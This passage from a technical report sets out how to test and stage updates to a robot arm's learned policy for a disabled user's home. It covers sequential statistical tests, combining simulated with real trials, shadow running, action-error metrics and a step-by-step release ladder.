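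Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy from the same training run. In 50 trials each, one version succeeded 56% of the time and the other 92%. STEP, a sequential method, would have stopped the comparison after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 1,500 in the full test and 554 for the better of two earlier sequential methods. Its largest saving over the earlier methods was 32%.

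STEP saves few trials when two versions perform about equally well, as the incumbent and the candidate should on most skills. It is most useful for quickly rejecting a candidate when the update has badly damaged a skill.

STEP handles only success and failure. Its successor, N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe, also accepts graded scores, such as half a point for grasping a cup without delivering it. To look for a regression, the tester starts with an evidence score X = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

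X ← X · [1 + ξ(r_old − r_new)].

Here r_old and r_new are the two versions' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair affects X. If the incumbent isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check X after every pair and stop when it reaches 20. If ξ = 0.5 and the candidate always scores 0.5 lower than the incumbent, each pair multiplies X by 1.25, and the test ends after 14 pairs.

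On five real tasks, N-SCORE with graded scores needed 286 trials in total for both policies, while STEP with success-or-failure scores needed 376. The full test had 500. For cutting an apple, graded scores showed which policy was better after 29 trials per policy, while success-or-failure scores still hadn't after 50. But the two kinds of score measure slightly different things, so a candidate that always gets the spoon to the user's lips but often fails to deliver the food could have the higher average graded score and still feed her less.

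A tester could adapt the same rule for non-inferiority by multiplying X by 1 + ξ(r_new + m − r_old) after each pair. With a 10-point margin and ξ = 0.5, each pair with equal scores multiplies X by 1.05, so 62 of them are enough for approval. One pair in which only the candidate fails multiplies X by 0.55, which cancels about 12 pairs with equal scores.

A manufacturer may also have several candidate policies to compare. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to rank them. When the method settles one comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the error allowance to the remaining ones. This cut real trials by up to half compared with a Bonferroni correction. The method can also use simulated results to choose which comparisons to favor, and a bad simulator can't make its conclusions less reliable. But even a good simulator helped only a little, reducing real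 trials from 204 to 195 on a towel-folding task where simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.89.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

A simulated copy of the home can run a thousand trials overnight, but the success rate it predicts may be wrong by many percentage points. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present SureSim, which uses a few real trials to correct the estimate from many simulated ones. SureSim uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique first developed to combine machine-learning predictions with a small number of real measurements.

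The tester runs n trials both on the real robot and in the simulator, from matching layouts, and N more in the simulator only. If Yᵢ is the real result of trial i and fᵢ is its simulated result, the simplest form of the estimate is

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ.

The first term is the average difference between the real and simulated results in the matched trials. The second is the average result of the extra simulated trials.

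Suppose the candidate policy attempts the lamp task from 20 layouts. It succeeds in 16 on the real robot and 14 in the simulator, so the simulator underestimates its success rate by 10 percentage points. In 1,000 more simulated trials, it succeeds 66% of the time. Adding the 10 points gives an estimated real success rate of 76%. The 20 real trials alone would have given 80%, but those layouts seem to have been a little easier than average, because the policy's simulated success rate was 70% on them and 66% in the larger set of trials.

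The benefit depends on whether the real and simulated robots fail from the same layouts. Suppose the real robot succeeded in every trial that succeeded in simulation, and in two that failed there. The gap Yᵢ − fᵢ then has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the real results. The combined estimate is about as precise as one from 34 real trials.

Now suppose the totals are still 16 and 14, but five trials succeeded only in reality and three only in simulation. The estimate is still 76%, but the gap has a variance of 0.39, which gives the estimate a standard error of 14 points. The 20 real trials alone have a standard error of 9 points, so the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

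The measured savings were also larger when real and simulated scores were more closely correlated. With 60 matched trials, SureSim saved more than 25% of real trials for a policy with a correlation of 0.72, and more than 20% for another with a correlation of 0.59. When the correlation was −0.05, it saved none. To strengthen the correlation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated result over many slightly different starting positions.

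*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with the N-SCORE paper, used the same technique in a test framework called MetaFine. A real arm had to grasp an E-shaped block. For π0.5, three sets of 20 real trials gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. With 1,000 simulated trials added, the estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%, closer to the 65% measured in 300 real trials. The standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 points to 2.6, and for an older policy, π0, from 5.8 to 2.9.

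Luck may explain part of this improvement. For π0.5, the real and simulated results differed in 19 of the 60 matched trials. The gap between them has a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results alone. For π0, the figures are 0.25 and 0.24. Because the gap varies more than the real results for both policies, the simulator should slightly reduce precision, and three sets are too few to show otherwise.

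For the invented home, the tester can check the variances after about the first 20 matched trials of a skill and stop using the simulator for any skill where it doesn't help. It may well help with the lamp, but is less likely to help with feeding, where simulators are weakest.

### A trial budget for one home

Testing is slow when a person has to run every trial. Cowling needed 17 days for 1,340 trials of up to 30 seconds each, or about 79 a day. A robot that resets its own scene could run 240 trials in an eight-hour night, or 1,680 in a week, if each trial took two minutes and there were no long stoppages. That is still short of the 2,540 needed to give a good candidate an 80% chance of passing a 10-point test on all ten skills.

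The table shows one way to spend a week on trials, split equally between the two versions. "Drop ruled out" is the smallest drop in success rate that the trials would have an 80% chance of ruling out if both versions succeed 95% of the time and fail independently.

| Skills and setting | Pairs per skill | Drop ruled out | Candidate's failure rate if it never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and blinds, overnight | 60 | 10 points | Below 5% |
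| Picking up a soft object, overnight | 120 | 7 points | Below 2.5% |
| Drinking, feeding, wiping and scratching, dry runs on a dummy overnight | 150 | 6 points | Below 2% |
| Fridge, blanket and rubbish, with the caregiver by day | 8 | 31 points, and only if the versions never disagree | Below 32% |

These figures assume independent trials, which is optimistic. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), simulated factory robots do one job after another without a reset, and each job depends on the state the last one left. According to the paper, counting such jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. In the home, a lamp nudged at midnight affects every lamp trial until morning. If lamp trials on the same night have a correlation of just 0.05, 60 of them in one night give about as much information as 15 independent ones. Spreading them over five nights raises that to 39.

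The tester could also find weak spots sooner by choosing the layouts more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes ways to choose which table heights, camera angles and object positions to test with only 100 real trials. But if the tester deliberately picks hard layouts, a simple average of the results will understate how well the robot usually does.

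The test with the user herself matters most but provides the least evidence. If she takes 20 bites from the candidate policy and none hurts her, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of bites would. Even after 299 harmless bites, the injury rate could still be almost 1%, which at 60 bites a day would mean an injury about every other day.

Suppose the household wants to show that feeding injures her less than once in 10,000 bites, a rate that would still allow about two injuries a year. The robot would need to feed a dummy 29,956 bites without an injury. At 240 bites a night, testing this one skill would take more than four months, and the count would start again with the next update.

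Measuring force provides more information per trial than counting injuries. If the spoon never presses with more than a third of the permitted force in 150 dry runs, that is better evidence than 150 runs that only stayed under the limit. But this evidence covers only the causes of force that occurred in those runs. No number of dry runs on a motionless dummy will measure the risk of the user sneezing while the spoon is in her mouth, so the safety layer has to protect her from that.

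## What can be learned by running the new policy without giving it control?

For a week, the robot can send the new policy every camera image and request that the current policy receives, while only the current policy controls the robot. Engineers call this shadow running. It exposes the new policy to the user's own kitchen, with cups wherever someone left them, without letting it touch her. But the log records only the motions the new policy proposed, not what they would have led to.

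### How shadow running works

The method comes from web services and driving software. In 2008, before opening its chat feature to 70 million users, Facebook had its web pages contact the new chat servers and simulate messages without showing anything on screen. Tesla later ran driving features in the background of customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls", according to its letter to California regulators, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after tests in a digital twin and before a limited live release.

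In the invented home, the incumbent might plan a new motion every two-thirds of a second, as the chess-playing arm did. Each time, the software also sends the candidate a copy of the images, joint readings and instruction. The candidate works out its own chunk of actions, which the software logs without sending anything to the motors. The software then uses the arm's geometry to turn both chunks into gripper positions, and calculates how far apart they are on average:

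D = (1/H) · Σ ‖p_new(h) − p_old(h)‖, summed over h = 1, …, H.

Here p_new(h) and p_old(h) are the positions the two versions propose for step h, and H is the number of steps the arm carries out before planning again. The software can compare wrist angles, speeds and gripper openings in the same way.

Some disagreement between the two policies is normal, because a policy such as π0.5 builds each motion from random noise. Even the incumbent would propose slightly different motions if it received the same image twice. X's *Diffy* (2015) describes a web-testing tool that handles similar randomness by sending each request to one server running the new code and two running the old code. If the old servers' responses differ from each other about as often as the new server's differ from an old one's, the tool ignores the difference. A robot could likewise run the incumbent twice on each image and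 set the alarm at a distance that the incumbent's two proposals exceed only 1% of the time.

A single alarm would still mean little. A one-minute task involves 90 plans, so even an unchanged policy would trigger about one alarm per task. The tester should look at the alarm rate for each skill. If the candidate triggers an alarm in 1% of plans when it wipes her mouth and in 12% when it feeds her, feeding needs a closer look.

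Running the incumbent twice and the candidate once takes about three times the usual computing power, and the extra work must never delay the robot's motions. A robot with only a laptop could save the day's inputs and run the candidate on them at night. This produces the same kind of proposals, but it doesn't show whether the candidate can run fast enough during the day.

### Why errors don't build up in the log

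Suppose that reaching for the cup takes nine plans, or six seconds, and that each of the candidate's plans would take the gripper 3 millimeters too far to the left. The incumbent does the moving, so the gripper is back on course before every new plan, and the log shows nine errors of 3 millimeters. If the candidate were in control, each plan would start from wherever the last one had left the gripper. Let eₖ be the offset in millimeters after plan k, and let a be the fraction of the previous offset that carries over. Then

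eₖ = a · eₖ₋₁ + 3, with e₀ = 0.

If the candidate corrects half of the offset with each plan (a = 0.5), the offset levels off at about 6 millimeters, which may be harmless. If it corrects none of it (a = 1), the gripper ends up 27 millimeters off, enough to knock the cup over. If the unfamiliar view from an off-course gripper makes the candidate's errors worse (a = 1.2), the gripper ends up 62 millimeters off. The log would be identical in all three cases because the candidate never receives an image from an off-course gripper during shadow running.

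An improvement can also look like a fault. Suppose the incumbent grips the tall cup 4 centimeters above the table, where it gripped the old cups, while the candidate has learned to grip it at 9 centimeters. The software records a 5-centimeter disagreement, just as it would if the candidate were about to miss an ordinary cup by that much. The incumbent then tips the cup, and the candidate receives images of a fall that its own grip might have prevented. The log won't show how the candidate would carry a well-gripped tall cup to the user's mouth, so a week of shadow running reveals very little about the skill the update was meant to fix.

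Large differences between the two versions are more suspicious in the nine other skills, where nobody intended a change. Agreement doesn't prove that a motion is right, though, since both versions may share a fault.

When the caregiver takes over with the joystick, the software can compare what the candidate would have done with what the caregiver did, which is a better reference than the incumbent's actions. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) describes a similar comparison in Tesla's shadow mode, between what Autopilot would have done and what the driver did. The home comparison has to use new corrections because the candidate has already trained on the first 40.

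### How well does action error predict success?

Researchers often measure action error, the difference between the motions a policy proposes and those a person demonstrated. Like shadow running, this scores proposals without carrying them out. Zhou et al. and Jain et al. both found that action error predicted real success poorly, and more recent experiments help explain why.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, calculated the action error of 82 policies on 25 demonstrations not used in training and compared it with the results of 930 trials on a small real arm. The task was to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The policies used four designs, including π0.5, and were trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations.

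Within each design, policies with lower error tended to succeed more often, but the number of training demonstrations alone predicted success just as well. Error had no clear relationship with success among policies of the same design trained on the same demonstrations, which is the comparison closest to choosing between two similar versions. Across designs, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success, and the design with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. This was partly because Cowling scored the designs over motions of different lengths. Two designs, π0.5 and a smaller VLA called SmolVLA, had motions of the same length. With 200 demonstrations, they had similar errors (5.11 and 4.98), but π0.5 succeeded in 73% of trials and SmolVLA in 38%.

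Nearly all of that gap came from trials in which the arm never moved. SmolVLA failed to start in 47% of all its trials, and the design with the lowest error failed to start in 96%. A set of demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the person demonstrating always moved. If a recording begins a few seconds before the person's first movement, the correct action in those opening images is to hold still, so a policy that never starts can even score well on them. When Cowling removed these idle stretches from the training data, success for the worst design rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, which the action error had not predicted. In the invented home, the caregiver's untrimmed corrections may contain similar pauses while they reach for the joystick.

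Shadow running could easily miss a candidate that never starts moving. The candidate would propose holding still, but the incumbent would start the motion anyway. The candidate would then receive images of an arm already moving and might propose sensible motions from there, so only the first one or two of 90 plans would look wrong. Cowling suggests testing for this by running the policy on images from before the arm starts and checking whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet tried this test on these policies. In a home, the software could run it every time the user asks for something.

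Averaging error over a whole task also hides errors at the moments that matter. Most of a motion passes through open space, where many paths are equally good, but a small error can make a grasp fail. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent watch videos of demonstrations and mark the decisive moments, such as grasping or fine alignment. They then measured error only at those moments, after smoothing the actions as the robot would and allowing for small differences in timing.

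Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for ordinary action error and −0.87 for the new measure, where −1 would mean that lower values always go with higher success. Choosing by the new measure would have selected the best policy, while choosing by lowest ordinary error would have selected one with a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower.

The results on a real arm were mixed, and each comparison involved only four policies. The new measure perfectly ranked how well the policies poured water. But policies with lower error tended to do slightly worse at unplugging a plug in unfamiliar surroundings. Different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations for that task, so a policy could score badly on the measure for not moving like the person who recorded the test demonstrations. The same could happen in a home where a weekday caregiver makes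 the corrections used for training and a weekend caregiver makes the ones used for comparison.

Action error works better for tracking a single training run. *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023) reports that, across four versions saved during one run, results on a real robot improved as error fell, and the error also showed when training had gone on too long. Huang and colleagues likewise found that error ranked policies perfectly when only the number of training steps differed. But a home update adds new data as well as more steps. When they varied the amount of training data, policies with higher ordinary error tended to perform better (a correlation of +0.90), while the measure based on decisive moments correlated with performance in the expected direction (−0.70).

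Software in the home should therefore report two kinds of disagreement separately: those in the last few centimeters before the robot grips something or reaches the user's lips, and those in open space. Even with separate reporting, a small disagreement doesn't justify skipping a real test.

### A staged update procedure on a simulated arm

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested shadow running as part of a complete update procedure. The same group studied which tests of swapped skill modules a tester could skip. This study also used a simulated arm, with separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects.

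The procedure has seven stages. The software registers a new module without activating it, puts it through four compatibility checks, tests it in isolation and runs it in shadow. If the results meet preset thresholds, the software activates the module, monitors it, and restores the old one if the new module's behavior drifts too far. It keeps a record throughout. The table lists the four checks and the equivalents the paper proposes for a robot with a single end-to-end policy.

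| Check | Question about a new module | Equivalent for a single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the rest of the system still call it correctly? | Does it take the same inputs and give the same kind of actions? |
| Permissions (the paper's term is "policy compatibility") | Do the robot's safety rules cover everything it may do? | Do the rules cover everything the new policy might do? |
| Behavior | How have success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries changed? | How have the same measures changed for the whole policy? |
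| Recovery | Can the robot still stop safely, fall back and restore the old version? | Can the robot still recover from the new policy's failures? |

Qin and colleagues compared this procedure with never updating and with installing every new version immediately. These were the results after six rounds of updates, averaged over 15 runs.

| Approach | Task success | Unsafe activations | Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule |
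|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install immediately | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Staged procedure | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The staged procedure avoided activating versions that led to unsafe behavior, but it gave up most of the benefit of updating. Robots updated this way had a success rate only about 2 points higher than robots that were never updated, compared with 7 points for immediate installation.

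The 60% figure is less precise than it looks. Its standard deviation of 49 points implies that every run ended at either 0% or 100%, so nine of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version. Elsewhere the paper gives 40%, from five runs, and 100% for the fourth round. Immediate installation was clearly more dangerous in this simulation, but how much more depended heavily on which updates came up in a given round.

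The four checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. According to the paper, later stages caught the other six. Shadow running found 40% of the regressions detected before activation, and isolated tests found the rest. When Qin and colleagues disturbed the robot after activation, for example with sensor noise or slower motors, rollback restored safe operation in only about 80% of attempts, even though the simulator can reset an arm instantly.

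The 40% figure probably doesn't apply to shadow running in a home. In the study, the shadow version ran in a parallel simulator, which would explain how the researchers could count its retries. Unstable retrying was the only type of regression that isolated tests missed completely. A candidate that never controls an arm can't fail a grasp and try again, so a log from the home wouldn't show unstable retries either. To reproduce the study's method, a manufacturer would have to feed live inputs from the home into a digital twin, and the results would be subject to all the twin's weaknesses.

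The faults may also have been easier to find than real ones. Qin and colleagues built them by hand, mostly to violate something that one of the four checks measures, and they acknowledge that faults from real training would be a stronger test. Loosening the checks' thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty versions blocked from 75% to 37.5%, while tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%.

The researchers estimated what each stage contributed by using the full procedure's logs to calculate what would have happened without it, instead of running the reduced versions. They estimated that unsafe activations would rise from 0% to 6.2% without shadow running, 10.4% without monitoring and 12.5% without isolated tests. They calculated figures for three other reduced versions the same way. They report that new runs of two of the six versions differed from the calculated figures by less than 2 points,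 but they also list both among the runs still to be done.

The paper defines its "false accept rate" as the share of faulty versions that get activated, but its figures don't fit that definition. It reports 0% for the four checks, although six of 24 faulty versions passed them, and 54% to 64% for an experiment in which the procedure caught every faulty version. Both figures make more sense as the share of good versions rejected. If so, the strictest setting, designed for robots that share a space with people, rejected 64% of good updates. A home robot would need that setting, so its user might wait a long time for an update that lets the arm hold her new cup.

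The robot in the invented home has a single VLA instead of separate modules, but Qin and colleagues argue that a retrained end-to-end policy is still a new version, so a robot can run the same checks on it before replacing the old one. They add that most robots in use still combine separate skills, and some newer designs mix the two approaches and need checks at both levels.

The stages apply to a single policy too, but the results may not carry over. Fine-tuning normally leaves a VLA's inputs, outputs and permissions unchanged, so the interface and permission checks would find little apart from errors such as mismatched action statistics. In the study, interface and permission faults made up 12 of the 18 that the checks blocked. The behavior check would have to catch a forgotten skill, and that check requires the candidate to carry out tasks somewhere.

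### What a week in the home can establish

Shadow running is a good way to find crashes. A candidate that runs out of memory after six hours, or outputs an invalid number when the kitchen is dark, will do so without moving the arm. Shadow running also shows whether the candidate is fast enough, if it runs live on the computer it will later use. If the arm needs a new plan every two-thirds of a second and the candidate sometimes takes a full second, the arm, perhaps while moving toward the user's mouth, would pause or continue with an old plan.

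The software can also check every proposed motion against limits on speed, workspace and distance from the user's face. There is some evidence that recorded inputs are good enough for this kind of check. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a method that calculates the effort and energy of a policy's proposed motions from recorded images, then uses these values to choose a control setting. The settings chosen from recordings were within 0.05 of those calculated while the policy controlled a simulated arm. This evidence doesn't extend to contact force, which depends on what the gripper actually touches.

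One proposal to swing the gripper through the user's face is enough to reject a candidate, or at least to stop and investigate. A clean log is weaker evidence. If she takes 60 bites a day and a week passes without a proposal outside the limits, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.7% of bites would produce one, assuming the bites are independent. This estimate applies only to bites in which the incumbent moves the spoon. The log provides even less evidence about skills she uses less often, since pulling up her blanket once a night gives only seven examples a week.

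The log can also help the tester choose which few real trials to run. Suppose the two versions agree closely in most feeding motions but propose spoon positions 3 centimeters apart whenever the bowl is on the left side of the tray. If the fixed suite doesn't include that layout, the caregiver can rebuild it from the saved image, with the dummy in the user's place, and run each version five times. The tester should keep these results separate from the suite's success rates. The disagreement may be harmless if the candidate's spoon reaches the dummy's mouth safely each time. If the spoon hits the dummy's cheek, the tester has found a fault that would otherwise have shown up on the user during an ordinary week of meals.

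## How should the new policy be given control, step by step?

In the invented home, the candidate policy should first move the arm through empty air, then handle objects while the user is out of reach, then bring things close to her at low speed, and touch her only at the end. This is a form of staged release, which means giving a new version control in steps and stopping if a step goes badly. Companies usually update a few machines first, but here there is only one robot, so the stages have to differ in task, place, speed and distance from the user.

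### How robot and car companies stage a release

According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, vehicle software updates usually go to a small group of cars first, and the company adds more only if that group stays within preset health limits. A small group can reveal faults that no single test car would, such as an update that works correctly but overloads the computer in some configurations, making it drop out at random.

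Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company released a learned walking policy for Spot, its four-legged robot. Engineers first checked in simulation that the policy did better in the scenarios they wanted to improve and no worse in hundreds of others. They then ran it on an internal fleet that walks day and night, on stairs and various floors and in simulated weather, for a total of more than 2,000 hours a week. Customers received the policy only after these tests. A single robot running nonstop would need about 12 weeks to match one week of the fleet's walking.

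*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement for robots that sort office waste. Each week, the latest policy went to 20 robots at practice stations ("robot classrooms"). Another 23 robots worked at 30 waste stations in three office buildings. The practice robots trained on random waste and on scenes copied from the offices. A household can similarly build test layouts from its own saved images.

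California law sets the order of the stages for driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, with 50,000 miles required in each phase for light vehicles. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, require a modified permit and more test miles.

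Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, promises in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that software updates relevant to safety get the same analysis as the first launch. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for that analysis and explains that approval also sets the conditions the cars may drive in (denser fog, for example), how fast the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are divided among cities. The people responsible for each test method propose targets before the review, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo has sometimes blocked a release, or restricted one already on the road, because of a single event.

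A household with a single robot can use several of these controls by limiting the conditions, fixing its targets in advance and letting someone other than the tester decide. The cap on miles, which here becomes a cap on bites, may be the most useful control because it limits the harm that can happen before anyone reviews the results. Suppose 150 clean runs on a dummy support a failure rate of at most 2% per bite. The chance of at least one failure in n bites is then at most 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five bites and 70% for the 60 bites of a full day. Five bites are enough for the first day, especially since her mouth may be harder to feed than the dummy's.

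Other controls depend on having many cars or many riders. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Waymo was giving driverless rides in Denver only to employees before opening the service to the public. Similarly, a caregiver could sit in the wheelchair for a few runs before the user does. These runs would be weak evidence about feeding the user, because a caregiver sits differently and can lean away from a badly aimed spoon.

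### Letting the candidate try first

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tested a way to give a policy control in stages while one robot works. In their system, ROBO-COP, a language model called the orchestrator writes short programs that combine scripted motions with calls to a VLA, initially π0.5. AI judges split each recording into skills and keep those that succeeded, even if the whole task failed. Another language model decides when there are enough recordings to justify fine-tuning and chooses up to four skills to target, such as picking up a coffee cup.

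The candidate then gets a trial window, W, of up to 25 attempts at the task. For the target skills, the orchestrator tries the candidate first. If the candidate fails, the orchestrator can call the incumbent or a scripted motion to finish the job. At the end of the window, the candidate has to meet two conditions:

succ(W) ≥ b − 0.1

r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − 0.1, for every admitted skill s with enough data.

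In the first condition, succ(W) is the share of tasks completed during the window, and b is the incumbent's recent success rate over up to 30 attempts. The second condition compares r_c(s) and r_inc(s), the rates at which calls to skill s finish under the candidate and the incumbent. Admitted skills are those targeted by previously adopted updates. They need protecting because ROBO-COP trains every candidate from the original pretrained weights, so a new candidate could lack something that an earlier update added.

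There are three possible outcomes:

- **Adopt:** the candidate meets both conditions, and a language model that reviews the logs confirms that the candidate itself performed the target skills. It replaces the incumbent, and its target skills join the admitted list.
- **Revert:** the candidate fails a condition or the review, and the incumbent stays. After five attempts that use the candidate, a reviewer can also end the window early if the candidate clearly keeps failing. Early adoption isn't possible.
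- **Starved:** the candidate moved the robot in fewer than five attempts. The system discards it without judging it.

Reviewing the logs matters because the fallback can hide a bad candidate. Suppose the incumbent completes 80% of tasks and the candidate completes 50%. If the incumbent takes over the tasks the candidate fails and completes 80% of them, together they complete 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, so the first condition would make a much worse policy look like an improvement.

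Zhang and colleagues tested ROBO-COP on ten simulated tasks, such as sorting recycling and stacking cans. For each task, the system made 100 attempts while learning and then 50 held-out attempts from new starting positions. ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of the held-out attempts. The same system with a frozen policy, which could improve only through the orchestrator's notes, succeeded in 64.8%. A version that retrained every 30 attempts and installed every retrained policy without checking it succeeded in 65.8%, so nearly all the benefit of retraining disappeared without the checks.

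Verification rejected 5 of the 12 candidates. In one task, returning a misplaced object, the unverified updates ended at 50% success while the frozen policy reached 92%. ROBO-COP rejected its first candidate for that task, adopted a later one and ended at 86%. Success during the learning period averaged 73.2% for ROBO-COP and 68.7% for the frozen policy, so trying out candidates did not reduce it.

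The researchers also ran three tasks on a real arm, with a trial window of only ten attempts and 20 held-out attempts per task. On a task with a lidded pot, ROBO-COP adopted an update and succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 35% for the frozen policy. On the second task, it rejected the candidate, and both systems stayed at 40%. On the third, it never requested training, and both systems scored 40%. When the researchers forced an update on that task and installed it without verification, success was 20%, or four fewer successes in 20 attempts. They didn't put the forced update through a trial window, so the result doesn't show that verification would have rejected it.

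### Adopted updates that made the robot worse

ROBO-COP adopted updates on six of the simulated tasks, and on three of those six it did worse than the frozen policy in held-out attempts. It took bananas out of a bin in 72% of attempts and found the biggest fruit in 76%, while the frozen policy succeeded in 90% on both tasks. π0.5 could often do both without an orchestrator. Across the three tasks of this kind, ROBO-COP averaged 80.0% and the frozen policy 89.3%. The incumbent already performs most of the skills in the invented home, so an update meant for the tall cup can improve them only slightly and could make them worse.

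A large part of the overall gain comes from one task, sorting blocks, where ROBO-COP scored 60% and the frozen policy scored 6%. The frozen policy had scored 61% during learning and its weights never changed, so the most likely cause of the drop is bad advice in the orchestrator's notes. Without this task, ROBO-COP's average lead falls from 9.0 points to 4.0. On another task, restacking cans, ROBO-COP rejected both candidates and kept the original weights, so its weights were identical to the frozen policy's, but it scored 62% and the frozen policy scored 32%. Each system had only one learning run per task, so luck and the notes could explain many of the differences between them.

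The trial window may also make a candidate look better than it is. During the window, the incumbent can finish tasks the candidate fails, but after adoption it is no longer available. The rule also tolerates a 10-point drop and uses only 25 attempts, so if b is 70%, a system with a true success rate of only 50% would still meet the first condition about one time in five. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes another automated system for improving robot policies, reports that its checks led to fewer mistaken promotions but not to better choices of policy. Checks in a home will probably have the same effect.

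The two conditions leave out most of what matters for a disabled user. Neither includes force, spills or distance to a person, so a candidate policy could slam the lid onto the pot every time and still pass. The tasks also involved no contact with people, and someone had to reset the real scene between attempts.

The list of admitted skills starts empty, so the second condition has nothing to check at the first update. In the invented home, the first cup update could destroy the lamp skill and still pass. At later updates, a skill can block adoption only if the candidate has used it at least five times in the window, and it might not use the blinds skill that often. A call also counts as finished if the arm merely stops moving, as it would with a spoon stuck against the user's cheek. ROBO-COP learned each task in a separate run, so the experiment didn't measure whether training for one task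 damaged the skills needed for another.

A manufacturer could repair most of this by putting all ten skills on the list before the first update and requiring, for every skill s that the candidate is to take over,

r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − m(s), n_c(s) ≥ n_min(s), F_c(s) ≤ F_max(s).

Here r counts a version's real successes on its own first tries, without rescues, and m(s) is the drop the household accepts for skill s. The number of tries, n_c(s), must reach a minimum, so a rarely used skill has to wait for more trials. The highest force in any try, F_c(s), must stay below a fixed limit.

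Most of these tries should also happen before the candidate does any real work. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tests the candidate and the incumbent in 30 fresh simulated episodes each, and promotes the candidate only if its average reward is within 10% of the incumbent's. The alternative in that paper is to install the candidate and watch for a drop in performance, which can reveal a worse policy only after it has started acting.

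### Correcting the orchestrator's notes

An orchestrator's notes go out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the incumbent policy kept tipping the tall cup, so the orchestrator noted that it should use a scripted grasp instead. After the update, the orchestrator would keep following that note and never call the improved skill.

ROBO-COP's software therefore revises the notes after every adoption. It marks advice against using the VLA as unverified for the current version and replaces any mention of the candidate with the name of the policy now in service. The advice and its history stay on file, but old failure counts no longer determine how much weight the orchestrator gives the advice, so the orchestrator can try the skill again.

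The software does the same after a rejection, because the orchestrator may have written during the trial window that the VLA can't grasp a cup, when only the candidate had that problem. If the note stayed unchanged, it would steer the orchestrator away from an incumbent that grasps cups well. If the candidate was starved, the software leaves the notes as they were.

This procedure doesn't change encouraging notes, which are the more dangerous kind in a home. A note such as "feeding works with the bowl on the left, no need to call the caregiver" describes the incumbent policy, so software should mark it as unverified too after an update. The orchestrator also shouldn't check whether the note still holds by trying the task, as ROBO-COP's orchestrator does, if that means putting a spoon in someone's mouth. It should leave feeding to the incumbent until the candidate has passed its feeding tests.

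### A ladder for the invented home

The steps below are this report's own proposal. They combine the limits that car companies set on a release with the skill-by-skill comparison of versions used in ROBO-COP. Nobody has tried them in a home, and the numbers are only starting points. The current policy stays in service throughout, and the new policy takes over a skill only after passing the steps that apply to that skill.

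| Step | Entry rule | Exit rule | Who must be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start-up checks**, motors off | A week of shadow running without a proposed motion outside the limits | Inputs, outputs and action statistics match, every plan arrives on time, and the robot can switch back to the incumbent | Nobody |
| **Empty-air motion** at quarter speed, with the user in another room | Start-up checks passed the same day | 50 short motions, five per skill, with no limit broken and every stop command obeyed | Caregiver with a stop button |
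| **Objects and dummy**, with the user out of reach, at quarter, half and then normal speed | Empty-air motion passed | Each skill meets its success, trial-count and force conditions at each speed | Nobody for the tests that are safe overnight, otherwise the caregiver |
| **Near the user and handover**, at no more than 5 centimeters per second | The skill has passed with objects, and the user agrees that day | Ten uses of each skill over at least three days, with no limit broken and no motion that alarms her | Caregiver beside her with a stop button |
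| **Contact with the body**, one skill at a time: blanket, cheek, mouth wipe, spoon | Handover passed, the skill has passed on the dummy, and she has a stop switch that works when her mouth is full | Five uses on the first day, ten on the second and 20 on the third (three nights for the blanket, one use each), with force below a third of the limit | Caregiver beside her with a stop button, and a therapist on the first day of each skill |

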